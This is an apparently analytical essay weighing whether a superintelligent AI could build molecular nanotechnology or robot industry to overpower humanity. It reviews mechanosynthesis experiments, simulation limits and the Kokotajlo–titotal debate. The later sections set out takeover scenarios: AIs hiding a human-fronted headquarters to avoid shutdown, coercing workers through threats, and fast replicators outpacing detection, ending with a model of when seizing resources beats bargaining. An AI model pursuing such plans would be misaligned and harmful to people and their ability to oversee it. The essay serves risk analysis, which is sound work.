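The experiments take place in an ultra-high vacuum, which a nanofactory would probably also need. Their extreme cold is a more important difference from a machine that would run warm. An arm's random thermal movement is proportional to the square root of the temperature, so it is less than an eighth as large at 4 K as at room temperature, and about half as large at 77 K. The redesigned tool's success at 77 K is therefore encouraging, but it covers only one reaction. The results at 4 K provide very little evidence about whether a warm machine could place carbon accurately.

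Cold also keeps atoms where researchers put them. The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 K, but this doesn't show how long they would last in a warm factory. However, a product doesn't have to be used in the conditions it was made in. Computer chips, for example, are made in vacuum chambers but work in ordinary air. If only the assembly needed to be cold, an AI could run refrigerated factories, though cooling would take energy and make them harder to build.

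Diamond could be more difficult to work with than silicon, because much of the company's success depends on using silicon. Heating the probe gives it a clean, flat end that the researchers can renew at least a dozen times, and they know from decades of earlier research what the surface should look like. Moriarty's group had neither advantage on diamond. Nanofactories might not need to be made of diamond, though, and titotal guessed that if they are possible at all, they will use something else.

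### Has anyone else checked the results?

All three main papers are preprints by people who worked for the company. Blue and colleagues declare a financial interest and patent filings. They say most of the data are not public because they are the company's intellectual property, though other academics may request them. At a physics congress in June 2026, Thanabalasingam (2026) presented the December work in a talk called *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* and said the paper had been submitted for peer review. In July, Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) still called the May paper a pre-publication study.

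*Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (MacLean, Savoie and colleagues, 2026) reports making the same carbon pairs in a different way, by using electrons to strip the hydrogen from small gas molecules on silicon. This makes it more likely that the company has identified its structures correctly. However, these researchers also work for the company, so the result isn't an independent replication.

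None of this is a reason to suspect the results. The papers explain their methods in detail, report failures as well as successes, and describe reactions that chemists have no reason to think impossible. But another laboratory would need the special molecules, a suitable probe and a very stable cold microscope to repeat the work, so confirmation could take time. Until then, the exact success rates are less certain than the basic finding that the method works.

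### Which doubts remain?

Smalley's "fat fingers" objection fails for these reactions. One molecule moved the reactive carbon while the silicon crystal held everything else in place, much as Drexler and his supporters had predicted. The "sticky fingers" problem appeared most clearly on bare silicon, where the carbon stayed on the surface only about half the time, but preparing the surface mostly solved it. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter, concludes that in these limited systems the two objections were "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". This conclusion is fair, although cryonics supporters have a reason to be enthusiastic because they hope nanotechnology will one day revive frozen patients.

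Smalley also predicted that the list of reliable reactions would be very short, and so far it is. Working in a vacuum, with no water or enzymes, the company has carried out four: removing hydrogen from silicon, removing silicon from silicon, adding carbon to silicon and adding carbon to carbon. By comparison, the Nanofactory Collaboration's simulations covered 65 reaction sequences. According to Biostasis, the company is now working on carbon groups that include hydrogen. The two ends of these groups differ, so a tool would have to control their orientation.

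titotal's doubts have had mixed fortunes. In 2023, titotal wrote that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and that the next problem would be to place another without the tool getting stuck. The company has now done both on silicon. titotal had even suggested that the Collaboration might have got useful results if it had studied silicon as well as diamond. Another worry was that two tools might fuse if their reactive ends met. Anchoring the tools to a surface, all pointing the same way, prevents this. The fear that tools would pick up stray hydrogen was partly justified, since this caused nine of the failures in May.

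Whether anyone has now built Moriarty's rudimentary 3D structure depends on what counts as one. The carbon arrives from above and the four-atom chains stand out from the surface, so this goes beyond sliding atoms around on it. But a chain four atoms long and attached at both ends is far simpler than a block, let alone a gear or a motor. Wang estimates that the company has demonstrated 60–70% of what a published plan requires of an early set of molecular tools. He concedes that it has not worked on diamond or combined several tools in one workstation. Even with a complete set of such tools, most of a nanofactory would still have to be built.

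titotal's larger point was that a self-copying machine must also collect raw materials, power itself and make all of its own parts. The company's experiments have not tested any of that. People still make the probes and the molecules, load them into the vacuum chamber and work out what went wrong. The estimate of 60 years looks less secure than it did, because it assumed that research would continue at a pace that left out the company's unpublished work. But a first step that took about 15 years and tens of millions of dollars is hardly evidence that the rest will be quick.

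### DNA and protein machines

The other experimental route uses the molecules of living things. A strand of DNA sticks to strands with a matching sequence, so researchers can design sequences that fold into a chosen shape, a technique called DNA origami. titotal mentions DNA spheres, cubes and flasks, and a DNA robot that targeted tumours in mice. Researchers in the UK have also made a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule, moves it and releases it when they change the acidity of the surrounding liquid.

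This approach makes it easy to produce robots in large numbers. A billionth of a mole of DNA robots, a tiny amount by a chemist's standards, contains 600 trillion of them, almost as many as it would take to place a gram of carbon in a year. They assemble themselves in warm water, without a vacuum chamber or a microscope. Non-biological molecules can assemble in a similar way. Technology Networks' *Scientists Create Atomically Precise Molecular Chains to Power Next Generation Tech* describes how researchers heated molecules on gold until they joined into ribbons a few atoms wide, whose electrical properties depended on the molecules used.

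But the builders have less control over where each bond forms, and the products are usually soft or limited to shapes that can assemble themselves. Drexler and Yudkowsky have both suggested using biological machines to build the first stiff ones, which would combine the large numbers of one method with the precision of the other. titotal doubts this would help, because a floppy biological arm would hold a reactive tool less steadily than a computer-controlled microscope does. Ribosomes are soft too, but a biological machine that made something like diamond would have to protect very reactive carbon from the water around it, which ribosomes don't have to do.

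## How quickly could a superintelligence build it?

Nobody can reliably predict how long this would take, because intelligence would speed up some parts of the work far more than others. A superintelligence could probably finish the design work quickly, and it would need fewer experiments than people do. But it would still have to run those experiments, and somebody would have to build the laboratories. Once it had a machine that could copy itself, the number of machines could grow very fast until energy and heat limited the growth.

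### From proteins to nanotechnology

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, designs new ones, and gets people to make them without knowing what they are for. The proteins form a crude machine that follows instructions. This machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. He allowed a week for all this, but he assumed an AI that thinks a million times faster than people, for which a week would be like 19,000 years.

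Yudkowsky's 2022 post "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" tells much the same story but adds an ending, quoted by titotal, in which the solar-powered replicators spread around the world, hide in people's bloodstreams and then strike. Yudkowsky called them "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase that titotal traced to one of his 2021 tweets. In November 2023 Yudkowsky commented that he now mostly said "covalently bonded" instead, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond mechanically. The new term allows for other materials, but the plan is the same.

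### Is the scenario a lower bound?

Yudkowsky calls this scenario a lower bound, not a prediction of exactly what an AI would do. He argues that a superintelligence could do at least this well, because it would find any plan he can think of and probably better ones. He made a similar point in 2008, when he wrote that an AI would choose another path if one was blocked.

Yudkowsky's plan sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if the plan would work. Similarly, a weightlifter who expects to lift 100 kg hasn't yet shown that a stronger person could lift at least that much. Yudkowsky says that detailed analysis supports his lower bound, but the best-known analysis, Drexler's, is mostly about how well a finished machine would perform. It gives much less evidence about how long it would take to get from proteins to the first such machine, so Yudkowsky's figure of a week is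 a guess.

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the scenario is only an example, so a flaw in it would not rule out the many other possible plans. This is partly right, but he chose this example because he thought it had been analysed unusually well. If it didn't work, that would be a reason to be somewhat less confident in plans that nobody has analysed.

### How much design could an AI do by thinking?

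To design a molecular machine, an AI would have to predict which bonds form and break. Quantum mechanics provides the equations, but electrons affect one another, so an exact calculation has to consider every way of arranging all of them at once. Suppose a molecule has n electrons, half of each spin (a magnetic property with two possible values), and n orbitals that they can occupy. The number of arrangements is

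[n! ÷ ((n/2)!)²]².

This number is 34 billion for 20 electrons and 1.9 × 10²² for 40 electrons, which is more than 500 billion times as large. The smallest diamondoid cage has 76 electrons, and an accurate calculation would need many more orbitals than electrons.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking every arrangement. Its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a system twice as large takes eight times as long. This is much faster than an exact calculation, but titotal, who runs DFT calculations for a living, says high-quality simulations can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

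DFT also makes errors, and even small ones matter because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier it has to cross. If a calculation gets the barrier wrong by an energy E, it gets the speed wrong by a factor of

e^(E ÷ kT),

where kT is the thermal energy, about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. An error of 0.2 electronvolts, which is not unusual for the cheaper versions of DFT, makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of about 2,400. An error of 0.04 electronvolts, close to what chemists call "chemical accuracy", still makes it wrong by a factor of about five.

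Machine learning mainly helps with speed. Researchers train a model on a large number of DFT calculations, and it can then predict the results of new ones in a tiny fraction of the time. In 2025, Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a training set of more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. But a model trained this way also reproduces DFT's errors, and it is least reliable for reactions unlike those in its training data. In June 2026, the Canadian company's researchers still had to run an experiment to find out which of two bonds in their tool would break.

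Yudkowsky's best reply is to point to AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein shapes without a planet-sized computer. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many of them about as accurately as laboratory measurements, using patterns learned from about 170,000 known structures instead of simulating how proteins fold. This is strong evidence that a problem can be solved in practice even when the exact calculation is infeasible.

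But experimenters had spent about half a century collecting those structures. Nobody has a comparable collection for mechanosynthesis, where published experiments cover four kinds of reaction and several hundred attempts. Predicting a protein's shape is also easier than designing a protein to do a new job. Researchers can now design proteins with new shapes and some new functions, but they usually have to make and test many candidates to find one that works well.

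In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, a fast AI builds nanotechnology about a week after it first becomes able to solve protein folding. The lack of nanotechnology six years after AlphaFold 2 suggests that knowing how proteins fold was only a small part of the problem. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold 2 was not a fast general intelligence.

Another objection is that the number of possible designs grows so quickly with their size that extra intelligence would hardly help. Yudkowsky (2013) discusses this using chess in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. If a program stays the same, each doubling of its computing power adds only a fixed amount to its rating. But programmers had recently improved chess programs much faster than engineers had improved the hardware, because better methods avoid most of the useless search. An AI could probably avoid most of the useless search through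 molecular designs too, and it would only need to find one that was good enough. However, a chess program has the exact rules and can test its strategies by playing millions of games against itself. A designer of molecular machines who relies on approximate rules will sometimes have to check them against real atoms.

### How many experiments would it need?

Experiments at this scale often fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the idea being tested. Philip Moriarty, the physicist who later tried mechanosynthesis on diamond, explained in 2004 that it took great patience to prepare a tip that could both image atoms and move molecules reliably. Even with a good tip, he had lost count of the experiments he had abandoned because a molecule stuck to it permanently. titotal adds that much of practical research is working out what went wrong last time, and jokes that no AI can yet tell when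 a careless colleague has been contaminating the samples.

A superintelligence should need fewer experiments because it would learn more from each one. Yudkowsky argues that the theoretical limit on how much it could learn from each is very high. An experiment with two possible outcomes can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 perfect experiments could pick out the right design from a million. Human researchers rarely come close to that efficiency.

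But unreliable experiments slow down even a perfect reasoner. If an experiment gives the wrong answer with probability p, the most information it can provide, in bits, is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Finding one design among a million takes about 20 bits. Here is how many experiments that would require on average, even if the AI chose every one of them perfectly:

| Chance of a wrong answer | Bits per experiment | Experiments needed |
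|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 30% | 0.12 | about 170 |

So an AI with dirty samples and poor equipment could need several times as many experiments as one with a good laboratory. The number is still small, but the calculation assumes that the right design is among the million and that each experiment can test half of them at once. In practice, an experiment might test just one design, and the AI might have to build new equipment first.

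Robots can already run some experiments with little help. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Outside chemists who checked the data concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials, partly because its software had misinterpreted the measurements. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a more useful result. GPT-5, working through Ginkgo's automated laboratory, tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and reduced the cost by 40%. People still handled the reagents and improved some procedures.

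These results show that an AI can plan and interpret large numbers of experiments when robots can already carry them out. Mechanosynthesis is harder to automate because it needs an extremely good vacuum and delicate probes that people prepare. titotal reports that Moriarty has suggested using machine learning to sort images, improve probe tips and position atoms, which would remove some of the tedious work. People or robots would still have to prepare samples and repair equipment.

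An AI could also direct people, but good advice doesn't guarantee good laboratory work. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether language models helped novices with a series of biology tasks. Of those with access to the models, 5.2% completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The trial is weak evidence about a superintelligence. It tested models from mid-2025, and a superintelligence would presumably give much better instructions and hire experienced technicians. With about 75 people in each group, these percentages amount to four people against five, so the trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The more relevant result may be that very few beginners succeeded with either kind of help, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in doing the work.

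### Building the laboratory

The AI would also have to build equipment. According to titotal, an AI that wants to develop nanotechnology in secret faces a dilemma. If it employs people in existing laboratories, they will work at human speed and won't finish within a few years. Without them, it needs a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build, and titotal thinks this would probably take more than a few years too.

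A simple calculation shows why the slow steps matter so much. Take titotal's guess of 60 years at the 2023 rate of research. Suppose that thinking takes up a fraction f of that time, and that an AI thinks s times faster than people but does everything else at the same speed. The project would then take

60 × [(1 − f) + f ÷ s] years.

If the AI thinks a million times faster, the second term almost disappears:

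| Share of the work that is thinking | Time the project would take |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years |
| 90% | 6 years |
| 99% | 7 months |
| 99.97% | about a week |

Faster thought alone would therefore cut the 60 years to a week only if nearly all of that time were spent thinking. That is hard to believe of a field where preparing a surface can take months.

But the calculation leaves out that better thinking would make many of the experiments unnecessary, and that an AI with a thousand laboratories could do much of the remaining work in parallel. Some steps would still have to happen in order, because each generation of tools would help to build the next. The AI's rate of progress would therefore depend heavily on how many laboratories and workers it started with.

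### Kokotajlo and titotal

This question about resources was central to a debate between titotal and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then working at OpenAI. In comments on titotal's essay, Kokotajlo agreed that ordinary human research probably wouldn't produce nanofactories in our lifetimes, but he was more interested in whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years or less. He thought that if they needed ten years or longer, they would probably find better ways to take over the world.

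Both gave rough probabilities:

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A diamondoid nanofactory is physically possible | About 80% | 0–10% |
| Something self-copying and better than ordinary life is possible in some material | 95% | Above 95% |
| A million superintelligences would soon build something like a nanofactory | Roughly 50% | Probably not |

titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed most about diamondoid. titotal argued that one unworkable step would ruin the whole process, and that researchers had already found several steps that might not work. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because Kokotajlo gave only about a 5% chance that the AIs' nanofactory would be diamondoid. He expected the AIs to find another material that was good enough long before they perfected the best one.

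The near-agreement in the second row is also less meaningful than it looks. Kokotajlo meant something "dramatically more impressive" than life that could make many different products, while titotal had no idea how far beyond bacteria such machines could go. The commenter Muireall pointed out that machines without diamondoid's stiffness would probably work more like cells, with steps that sometimes fail and a system for repairs. An AI might therefore find another material easier to work with but get a much less powerful technology.

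Kokotajlo thought that a million superintelligences would easily come up with clever ideas, but that a lack of either experimental data or computing power would hold them back. Nobody knows how much more data or computing power the problem requires. It could be ten times what humanity has used so far, or a billion times. Since a million superintelligences could do vastly more research than people have done, he thought there was about an even chance that it would be enough. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck. Kokotajlo replied that people would only do the physical work for the AIs, so they wouldn't have to work at the usual pace of human research, and that the AIs might build an automated laboratory in a year or two. Both admitted that their numbers were guesses.

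titotal and Kokotajlo differ because they assume the AIs already control different amounts of the world. titotal had in mind an AI working in secret, with only the help it could hire or trick people into giving. Kokotajlo imagined superintelligences working openly with "an obedient human nation of servants". His estimate of a 50% chance within a few years is reasonable if the AIs have a whole country's factories and technicians. An AI without those resources would face titotal's dilemma.

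titotal doubted that so many superintelligences would cooperate, since some might betray the others in return for human help. Some of the obedient nation's citizens might also warn the rest of the world. If the AIs could control people well enough to prevent this, titotal asked, why would they need nanotechnology?

Kokotajlo's estimate is weak support for premise 3, that the AI gains the power to take what humans hold, because it concerns an AI with an obedient nation, which already has much of that power. The estimate makes it plausible that nanotechnology would help such an AI finish taking over, but it provides little evidence on whether an AI with no factories of its own could use nanotechnology to start.

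### How fast could the machines multiply?

Suppose an AI did build a machine that could copy itself, weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium. After n doublings there would be 2ⁿ machines. To reach a total of a billion tonnes, their combined mass would have to grow by a factor of 10²⁷, which takes 90 doublings:

| Time for each doubling | Time to reach a billion tonnes |
|---|---|
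| 1 hour | Under 4 days |
| 1 day | 3 months |
| 1 month | 7½ years |
| 1 year | 90 years |

The last ten of the 90 doublings would produce 99.9% of the total mass, because the machines would weigh only about a million tonnes after the first 80. Starting with a one-kilogram factory would save 50 doublings, but the remaining 40 would still take 40 years if each took a year.

A shortage of energy would soon limit such growth. In "Some Limits to Global Ecophagy", Robert Freitas (2000) studied how quickly replicators could consume the living world. He assumed they would use about 100 million joules per kilogram converted. At that rate, machines that doubled every hour would need about 14,000 TW during the final doubling in the table, or 700 times humanity's present energy use. If they ran on sunlight and used a fifth of what reached the ground, they would have to cover four-fifths of the planet.

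A replicator that ran on sunlight could copy itself quickly only if it was very thin. By the same figures, a machine that weighed one kilogram per square metre would need about five weeks to collect enough energy for a copy, while one that weighed a gram per square metre would need less than an hour. Either kind would slow down once its copies started shading one another.

The machines would also give off heat. Freitas calculated that replicators would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere if they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C. Faster replicators would run hotter and be easier to detect.

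However, this speed limit holds only if a global agency watches for unexplained heat and can respond to what it finds, as Yudkowsky points out in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI that didn't mind being noticed could go faster. If the machines finished in one month instead of 20, they would release heat 20 times as fast. If they kept releasing heat at that rate, Balbi and Lingam's formula would give an eventual warming of about 60 °C.

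The limit is also irrelevant to an attack that doesn't consume the biosphere. One gram of replicators for every person on Earth would come to 8,000 tonnes. At Freitas's rate, making them would take as much energy as humanity uses in 40 seconds. Energy and heat would therefore slow an AI building an enormous industry but would barely hinder one building weapons. The harder part would be making the first working machine.

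### What happened to earlier forecasts?

People have repeatedly expected molecular nanotechnology too soon. According to titotal, Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that Drexler had given a rough date of 2015 and that his own guess was "no later than 2010". The Nanofactory Collaboration quotes a 2006 article by Mihail Roco of the US National Science Foundation, who expected that after 2015–2020 there would be systems of molecular devices that work in far more environments than proteins can. The Collaboration thought complex medical nanorobots might be possible "perhaps by the 2020s".

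The Collaboration's plan was to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. By mid-2026, nobody had publicly demonstrated the first stage, mechanosynthesis on diamond, which left about four years to complete that and all the later stages.

Lack of money is part of the explanation. The Nanofactory Collaboration said its projection assumed ideal funding of $1–5 million a year for the next five years. Its members contributed time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and about $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, so the forecast was not tested under the conditions it assumed. But the later Canadian project was much better funded and was also still at an early stage in 2026. The Collaboration's first comprehensive description of how to get to a nanofactory did not appear until 2025, long after people had started predicting when one would arrive.

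Kokotajlo thinks such failures provide very little evidence about what a million superintelligences could do. He notes that people in the 19th century could have predicted many of the 20th century's inventions, such as aeroplanes, even though they couldn't have said how to build them. This is a good reason not to dismiss nanotechnology just because someone's first design didn't work. But the forecasters were also wrong about timing, because they underestimated how much work it takes to turn a promising calculation into a working machine. Yudkowsky's estimate of a week relies on the same kind of judgement. Even if a superintelligence did in two years what would take people 60, it would take about a hundred times as long as he guessed.

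## Does the argument need nanotechnology?

In the argument, nanotechnology lets an AI run its own industry without human workers and overpower people with few resources. Ordinary robots could probably replace human workers eventually, and a very large number of cooperating AIs might overpower people with existing kinds of weapons. But these routes would take years instead of days, and for much of that time the AI would need people to keep it running.

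### What would an AI have to run by itself?

Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a test of self-sufficiency in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The test is whether AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Today's AIs would fail because they depend on power plants that people run. AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everyone in a world like ours would also destroy itself.

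Power would be the most urgent problem, since a grid without operators or repair crews could fail within weeks. The AI would also have to maintain its buildings, cooling systems and robots. Chips can last for years, so it could put off replacing them. At first, it could also run more copies of itself on the same hardware by making its software more efficient. To keep growing, though, it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

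A few AIs could survive on much less. An AI chip that draws 700 watts would need about 20 square metres of solar panels, at the 34 watts per square metre used earlier, plus batteries for the night. Robots could scavenge more chips and panels from empty cities. But salvaged parts would eventually run out, and an AI that always wants more resources would have given up a world economy that could keep producing them.

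Chip-making may be the hardest part to take over. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge, such as which settings a particular machine needs, is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also considers chip factories the main difficulty, but guesses that building the infrastructure might take only about a year.

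Lee's example is strong evidence that an AI could not take over and run a chip factory it had never worked in. The evidence is much weaker if the AI had spent years running the machines alongside the experts, because it would have learned most of the settings before the experts disappeared.

### How good are the robots?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), by Denain and Rivière of the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most of these robots couldn't do much useful work, and customers bought them mainly for research or marketing. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, which do a lot of useful work in factories, but their production was doubling only every eight years.

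Researchers disagree about whether robots are held back mainly by their bodies or their brains. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, blames the brains. He points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and that today's AI-controlled robots can fold laundry and assemble boxes with simple grippers. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have a fine sense of touch, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot may need repairs after a few days.

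The remote-controlled arms show that a machine with a skilled operator can do difficult physical work. But people maintained those arms and used them only where sending a person was dangerous or impossible, so the example doesn't address Lee's point about repairs. Lee cites a company whose delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profits are part of the reason.

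Factories also still need people. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at a plant meant to produce up to 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Lee expects companies to keep automating 95% to 99% of a job and hiring a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor.

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, production would take time to catch up. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest components are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million.

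That could be enough to matter, since Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. A robot working around the clock would put in about four times as many hours as a person on a 40-hour week, so ten million robots could at best replace about 42 million workers. To do that, they would have to be as fast and versatile as people and hardly ever break down, which Lee doubts. On the other hand, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they don't count the help robots could give in building more robots.

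Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of this within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years. Both are mostly judging how soon human companies will automate their industries, so even Lee's estimate doesn't rule out a superintelligence automating them much faster. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

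### How fast could a robot-run industry grow?

Binder estimated how fast an economy could grow if robots did all its physical work. He used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with its buildings and equipment. Aluminium smelting, for example, needs electricity, ore and machining. In his model, he then replaced the human workers with robots and chips, which the economy can manufacture, and calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together.

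Suppose an economy makes only machinery, and $100 of machinery can make $70 of extra machinery a year, after covering its own materials and repairs. If every new machine is immediately used to make more, the stock doubles in about a year. Today's economies grow much more slowly because they consume about four-fifths of what they produce and lack the workers to staff extra factories.

Binder's results depend on what the economy does with its output and how it gets its energy:

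| Assumption | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Reinvest everything, ignore construction delays | About 1 year |
| Reinvest everything, include construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Reinvest half of output | 20 months |
| Stop burning fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Electricity supply, starting from today's economy | About 4 years, then 2 more |

These figures assume an AI that can do any human job, but they don't assume any new science. A superintelligence would probably improve on the production methods of 2017. Binder also finds that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the growth rate. This partly answers Lee's worry about repairs, because a robot that wears out ten times as fast costs roughly ten times as much to keep in service. Binder's finding doesn't address jobs that robots can't do at all.

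Binder argues that a few such jobs wouldn't matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could leave the other 19 to machines, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. This is a good reply to economists who doubt that growth could be so fast, if the displaced workers could learn the remaining jobs and move to where they were needed. But an economy that needs people for one task in 20 would stop if they died, so the last few tasks might keep an AI from being self-sufficient even if they barely slowed its growth.

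### Would an AI keep the workers it needed?

An AI that needs people to run its power plants has a strong reason to keep them alive until it can replace them. If it killed them before then, it would lose the use of its own hardware, which is worth far more to it than their wages.

The AI's need for human workers would not protect everyone equally. Even 80 million workers would be only 1% of humanity. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and many others to support them, and the AI might not know whose work it could safely do without, so harming anyone would be risky at first. As it automated more of the economy, it could work with a smaller and smaller group. Lee doubts that this group could shrink to a few thousand while people were still needed, because the jobs that are hard to automate are scattered around the world, and a material that comes from a mine in Chile, for example, requires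 somebody at that mine.

An AI could need human workers without having to bargain with them. Cotra notes that AIs might take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society by watching people through cameras and instructing them through earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts that people would put up with it. Their ability to refuse would depend on how well the AI could threaten them, and it could carry out a threat more easily against a few thousand people than against tens of millions.

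### Could AIs overpower people without new physics?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs wouldn't have to be smarter than people to defeat them. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He supposes that AIs can do anything a person can do from a computer, and that they work together against humanity.

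His argument starts from the fact that it takes much more computing power to train an AI than to run it. The number of copies that a developer could run for a year is roughly

copies = computing power used in training ÷ computing power one copy uses in a year.

For example, if training took 10³⁰ operations and each copy used 10¹⁴ operations a second, the developer could run about 320 million copies. Karnofsky similarly estimates several hundred million, which is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on each one.

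Such a population could break into computer systems, recruit human allies and develop weapons. Engineered diseases are one danger that would not require new physics. People might try to switch the AIs off, so Karnofsky imagines them setting up a "headquarters", property that human allies own on paper, where the AIs could run servers and build military equipment. He doesn't think having many competing AIs would protect people, because people's safety would depend on whether the AIs sided with one another.

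Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack us over the internet. But those people would have their own farms and power stations, while the AIs would start out in data centres that humans supply with electricity and spare parts. Several hundred million remote workers could plan and hack on an enormous scale, but they couldn't repair a transformer. A hidden headquarters would have the same problem, because it would have to buy fuel and components from the economy it was fighting.

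Karnofsky accepts that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for the AIs, but his main scenario largely avoids the problem. In it, companies and governments spend years putting AIs in charge of robots, vehicles and weapons because this is profitable, and the AIs mostly behave well until they are strong enough to win. I think his argument is convincing for a world that has already put AIs in charge of these machines, if the AIs cooperate as he assumes, but much less convincing for one in which people still do nearly all the physical work. A superintelligence would still need something to fight with, even though it would be better than his AIs at finding allies and hiding its plans.

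### Is nanotechnology a bad example?

Some people who take the risk seriously think that talking about nanotechnology makes it sound like fiction. In *For FAI*, a LessWrong discussion about whether the example puts supporters' "best foot forward", one commenter said that an argument going straight from a smart computer to nanobots would once have led them to dismiss the whole movement as "soft science fiction". The commenter thought that people who invoke technologies that may be physically impossible, without explaining them in detail, sound like cranks with their own theories of physics.

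Defenders reply that people keep asking how an AI could win, and any answer has to include a specific example, such as nanotechnology. They add that the conclusion doesn't depend on the example. Some also worry that using familiar weapons as the example would encourage people to imagine a film in which humanity finds the AI's hideout and wins.

Yudkowsky and Soares keep nanotechnology out of the main argument of their 2025 book. In its takeover story, they deliberately assume that the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, in the book's online supplement, they say their guess that a superintelligence could develop such technology "isn't critical to the argument". They still think a superintelligence would most likely find something at least as powerful, and that humanity would then lose.

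This was a sensible change, because a reader who thinks nanofactories are impossible can now disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about chemistry and still consider the rest of their case. But the example also explained how the AI could replace human industry in only days. Someone who defends the conclusion with robots and factories instead can't assume the same speed.

### What if only the slow routes exist?

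Without nanotechnology or something equally fast, an AI would probably depend on people for years after it became much more capable than they are. By Binder's figures, doubling the electricity supply alone would take about four years. The AI would also need mines, chip factories and millions of robots, which would be much harder to hide than a flask of proteins. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* says the robot economy would probably have to grow to about the size of the present world economy, and concedes that hiding it could be difficult.

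People would therefore have more warning, but they might not recognise it, because robots that an AI could later turn against their owners would look just like robots that were making them rich. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that in revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win. Cotra suggests tracking how many people could die without affecting the AIs. If that number rose towards the whole population, it would show that people were becoming less important, even if every AI was still behaving well.

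The extra years would also give people more time to bargain while the AI still needed their work. They could use that time to keep people in some essential jobs, though every company would save money by automating its own. Even slow growth could endanger people through waste heat within nine to 18 years, if a robot-run industry used nuclear power and its energy use doubled every one to two years.

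## When does taking become cheaper than bargaining?

Taking becomes better for the AI than bargaining when the resources people want to keep are worth more to it than its trade with them plus what it would lose by overpowering them. Otherwise, some deal would suit both sides better than a fight. They could still fail to reach it, because each may misjudge the other's strength or have no reason to trust its promises.

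### A simple model

Let W be what the resources that humans hold are worth to the AI. Let t be the value of the trade that it would lose by seizing them, and c the cost of seizing them, including the risk of failure. If a deal leaves people with resources worth h to the AI, the AI gets W − h + t. If it takes everything, it gets W − c. The deal is at least as good for the AI when

h ≤ t + c.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate this:

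| | AI that still needs people | AI with its own industry |
|---|---|---|
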